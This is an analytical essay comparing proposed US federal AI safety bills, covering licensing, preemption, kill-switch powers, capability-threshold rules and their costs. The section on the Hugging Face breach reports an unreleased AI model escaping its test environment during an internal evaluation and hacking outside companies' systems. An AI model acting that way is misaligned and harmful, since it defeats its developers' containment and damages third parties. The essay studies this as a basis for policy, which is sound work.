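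The SAFE AI Act would address this problem by setting standards in advance. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, even without an emergency.

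A regulator can use these powers well only if it understands the models. FRONTIER would rely on licensed private experts for this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this approach because it would draw in people who have worked at AI companies and insurers, and because experts can update their methods without a new law. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, replies that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances is strong for biology and cyberattacks, where some of the relevant intelligence is secret. SAFE would instead put government employees in the companies, which works only if the government can hire enough people whom those companies also want to hire.

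Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months, and officials who based their standards on today's models would be applying them to very different ones.

### Federal floors and ceilings

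A weak federal law could reduce the total demands on developers if it cancelled stricter state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but negotiators have kept proposing narrower versions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block models, while overriding state AI laws. In July, FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal matters (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

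Trahan's revised version would cancel only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not signed on. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. Developers reasonably complain that following 50 sets of rules would be expensive, but so far only a few states have laws of this kind, and those laws overlap a good deal. A federal law that overrides stronger state laws would be easier to defend if its duties were as strong as SAFE's.

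### Approval before release

A licensing law requires a company to wait for the government's approval before releasing its model, while a power to block lets the company release it unless the government objects. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on licensed private organisations for testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that a law should make every company accept them.

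Another bill would work like an approval process with a time limit. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

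This bill is narrower than MONITOR or SAFE, but it fits the argument about misuse more closely because it concentrates on the weapons and attacks that a malicious user might want help with. The time limit protects developers from open-ended delay, but it also lets them release a model if the agency misses the deadline. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, so a 60-day review of Opus 5.5 would still have been under way when Mythos 5.2 came out. With several companies releasing models at that pace, an understaffed agency could end up approving many of them by default.

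Removing the time limit could make users wait much longer for a model's benefits. Reviewers could reduce the harm from this delay by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

Licences also tend to protect companies that already have them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that FRONTIER does this by tying its duties to heavy spending on AI research and development. But the exemption also limits what the law can prevent, because a threshold based on size can't spare small developers and still cover every capable model. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model trained with about a seventeenth of the computing power in SB 53's threshold, would fall outside FRONTIER for this reason.

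Some licensing proposals have aims well beyond safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan by Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, to require every AI company to obtain a public charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Boards would include union and public-interest members, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The plan would also require federal approval for high-risk systems, which a legislator concerned only with catastrophic misuse could support without the rest.

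### Prohibition

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban "superintelligence". Their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the government. The bill would also suspend the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. Companies that broke the law could be split up, and their executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

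The article points out that regulators would have to decide when a model's improvements across many abilities had gone too far. This is hard to judge because models already exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others, and anyone who could face decades in prison for breaking the law would want a clearer standard.

The permanent ban is poorly targeted at catastrophic misuse, because a model could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid long before it matched people at everything else. Such a model would probably remain legal once the department had set its requirements, so protection against misuse would depend on those requirements, which the bill leaves the department to write later. Until then, the suspension would have more effect, since it would stop stronger models from appearing in the United States. But it would not withdraw the models people already have,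 and it would delay defensive uses.

Casar responded to Amodei's November outline by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Someone can agree with him and still prefer one of the laws higher in the table.

### What the Hugging Face breach supports

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER. The breach gave both bills urgency, although FRONTIER grew out of the June draft, which predated the breach. In September Gottheimer and Lawler cited the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways to track and control AI agents. In November Jacobs, arguing for SAFE, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

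The agents belonged to OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the incident involved an unreleased model and happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks. The breach is therefore strong evidence for the argument from loss of control but much weaker evidence for the argument from misuse.

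Customer checks and pre-release approval would not have prevented the breach, because the model was still inside the company. Secure test environments and SAFE's tests before internal use are more relevant. These measures deal mainly with loss of control, as do SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities and its liability for unintended actions that models take against outsiders. None of them would do much to stop someone from lying to a chatbot to get help with a virus.

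The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill closest to the Hugging Face breach, might not have covered it. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to others, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and be able to shut these systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. But the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during such a test with a model that OpenAI wasn't offering to anyone.

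Some duties would help with both problems. A company that has tested its model for hacking skills knows how tightly to contain it and how carefully to choose its customers. Protecting the model's weights keeps criminals from stealing them and may make it harder for an AI agent to copy itself elsewhere. Legislators who want to cite the breach as a reason to prevent misuse should start with these duties and look for separate evidence for any rules about customers.

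### Rules that depend on test results

A law could require developers to test every frontier model but reserve strict requirements for models that reach a set threshold. People in the field call these "if-then" rules. For example, if a model raised novices' success at a harmless stand-in for weapons work by 15 percentage points compared with using the internet alone, its developer would have to check customers' identities, run filters that outside testers had failed to get past, and keep the weights private. The developer of a model below the threshold could sell it with few restrictions or publish its weights.

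Basing the heavy duties on what a model can do, rather than on its size, would answer Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It would also make it easier for people who disagree about the danger to agree on a rule. A sceptic who expects models to stay below the capability threshold gives up little by accepting the rule, while someone who expects models to cross it gets the safeguards when they do.

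The saving could be large. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and full safeguards cost $50 million per model, or $1 billion a year for all of them. Suppose also that these safeguards, like the earlier testing law, cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 30%. They are then worth their cost if the yearly chance of such an attack without them is above 1 in 300.

Now suppose that a test costs $5 million per model and flags four of the 20, which together account for 80% of the danger safeguards could remove. Testing all 20 costs $100 million and safeguarding the four costs $200 million, for a total of $300 million. The rule cuts the chance of an attack by 24% (0.8 × 30%) and is worth its cost if the yearly chance is above 1 in 800. Dropping the tests and safeguarding all 20 models would raise the reduction to 30% but cost another $700 million. That extra spending would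 be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were above about 1 in 86, higher than even the most worried adviser's estimate.

The rule's benefit depends on the accuracy of the tests, though. If they flagged the wrong four models, and those accounted for only 10% of the danger, the rule would cut the chance of an attack by 3% and would break even only at 1 in 100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, objects that such plans rely on evaluations and audits whose methods do not yet exist.

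In biology the best tests are also too slow to run between releases. The laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit people and analyse the results, and Anthropic's last two major releases came seven weeks apart. A law would have to use quicker substitutes such as written tests, which made the 2025 models look more dangerous than they proved to be in the laboratory. The law could let a developer appeal against a written result by paying for a laboratory trial, which would also produce the evidence that both sides of the debate lack.

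A developer has a strong incentive to prefer a test that its model will pass, so somebody else should choose the test and the threshold. Amodei's November outline would require companies to meet thresholds before they advance their models further, and SAFE would have the government set its own standards. Either would improve on the present system, in which Anthropic can revise the definition of a dangerous result as its models get close to meeting it.

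Legislators also have to decide how to treat an inconclusive test result, as with Claude Opus 4. Counting it as a pass lets a developer gain by testing badly, whereas counting it as a fail gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. The extra duties can end once a good test shows the model is below the threshold.
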